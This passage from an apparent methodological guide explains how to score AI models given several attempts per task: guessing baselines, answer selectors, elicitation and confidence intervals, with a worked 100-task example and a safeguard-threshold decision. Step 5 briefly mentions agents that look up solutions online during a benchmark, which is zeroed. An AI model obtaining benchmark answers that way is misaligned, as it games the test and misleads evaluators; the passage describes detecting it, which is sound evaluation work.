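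4. Measure the guessing baseline with the same number of attempts, and show how much of the coverage it could explain.

5. Read the answers that passed, beginning with tasks that have only one or two passes. Look for weak tests, correct answers reached by bad reasoning, and solutions that the agent found online. For FrontierCode 2.0, Artificial Analysis scans the record of each attempt and gives it zero if the agent looked up the solution. Check the key on tasks with no passes as well.

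6. Try to recover answers to the tasks that have no correct sample. The evaluator can have the model judge the keyed answer, change the prompt or tools, or fine-tune the model on other tasks. Give the model the same number of extra attempts with the original settings, since some tasks will succeed simply because it had more tries.

7. State the full budget, including attempts, computing costs and hours of expert help. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that a narrow focus on accuracy has produced agents that are needlessly complex and expensive. Coverage has the same weakness, because anyone can raise it by paying for more samples.

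### A report on 100 tasks

As a worked example, suppose an evaluator gives a model eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, and gets these results after checking the grading:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| First answer correct | 40 |
| First answer wrong, but another of the eight correct | 18 |
| No correct answer in eight, but one found after elicitation | 10 |
| No correct answer found | 32 |

A list of the eight most common answers would also have solved three of the 18 recoverable tasks, and none of the other 97. The evaluator also tests a selector, which finds the correct answer on nine of the 18 recoverable tasks but spoils two of the 40 correct first answers. These are the resulting scores:

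| Measure | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 40% | 31–50% |
| Selector's choice | 47% | 38–57% |
| Coverage with eight attempts | 58% | 48–67% |
| Coverage without the three guessable tasks | 55% | 45–64% |
| Solved at any point, including after elicitation | 68% | 58–76% |

The selector and the first answer were scored on the same tasks, so it is better to compare them task by task than by the first two intervals, which overlap a lot. The selector changed the result on 11 tasks, nine for the better and two for the worse. If it were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6.5% of the time. The selector probably helps, but the evaluator should test it on more tasks before relying on it.

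The system with the selector has 11 selection failures: nine recoverable tasks that it missed and two answers that it spoiled. A perfect selector would add 11 points. Some of those points might come from the three guessable tasks, where the model may not have had a good reason to prefer the correct answer. The evaluator should read the reasoning on these tasks before ruling them out. Normalised for guessing, coverage is 55/97, or about 57%.

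The ten tasks recovered through elicitation need a comparison, because extra attempts alone might have solved some of them. Suppose the evaluator tried three new set-ups, with eight attempts each, on the 42 tasks that had no correct sample, and also made 24 more attempts per task with the original settings. If the original settings solved four of the ten tasks, the model didn't need elicitation for those four and had probably just been unlucky at first. The other six are better evidence that the new set-ups helped. The guessing baseline also has to allow for the extra attempts, because a longer list of common answers may solve some of these tasks too.

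The remaining 32 tasks are unresolved. The model has now failed each of them 32 times with the original settings, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 9% on any one task. It might still solve some of them once in 20 or 50 attempts, or with an untried set-up. The report should call them "unresolved after 32 ordinary attempts and 24 with elicitation" rather than capability gaps.

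Most of the 2,816 attempts went to elicitation. The main test took 800, and the new set-ups and the comparison took 1,008 each. An evaluator who can't run that many could apply the last steps to a random sample of the 42 tasks and estimate the results for the rest.

The choice of score could also decide whether a developer adds safeguards. Suppose the developer has promised to add them if the model can solve half of the tasks. The first answers and the selector's choices both score below 50%, while coverage is above 50% with or without the guessable tasks. If the tasks involve exploiting software that an attacker can test in private, the developer should use coverage and add the safeguards. If they involve advice that users can't check, the selector's 47% is the relevant score. Its interval extends well above 50%, though, so the developer would need more tasks to be confident that the model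 is below the threshold.
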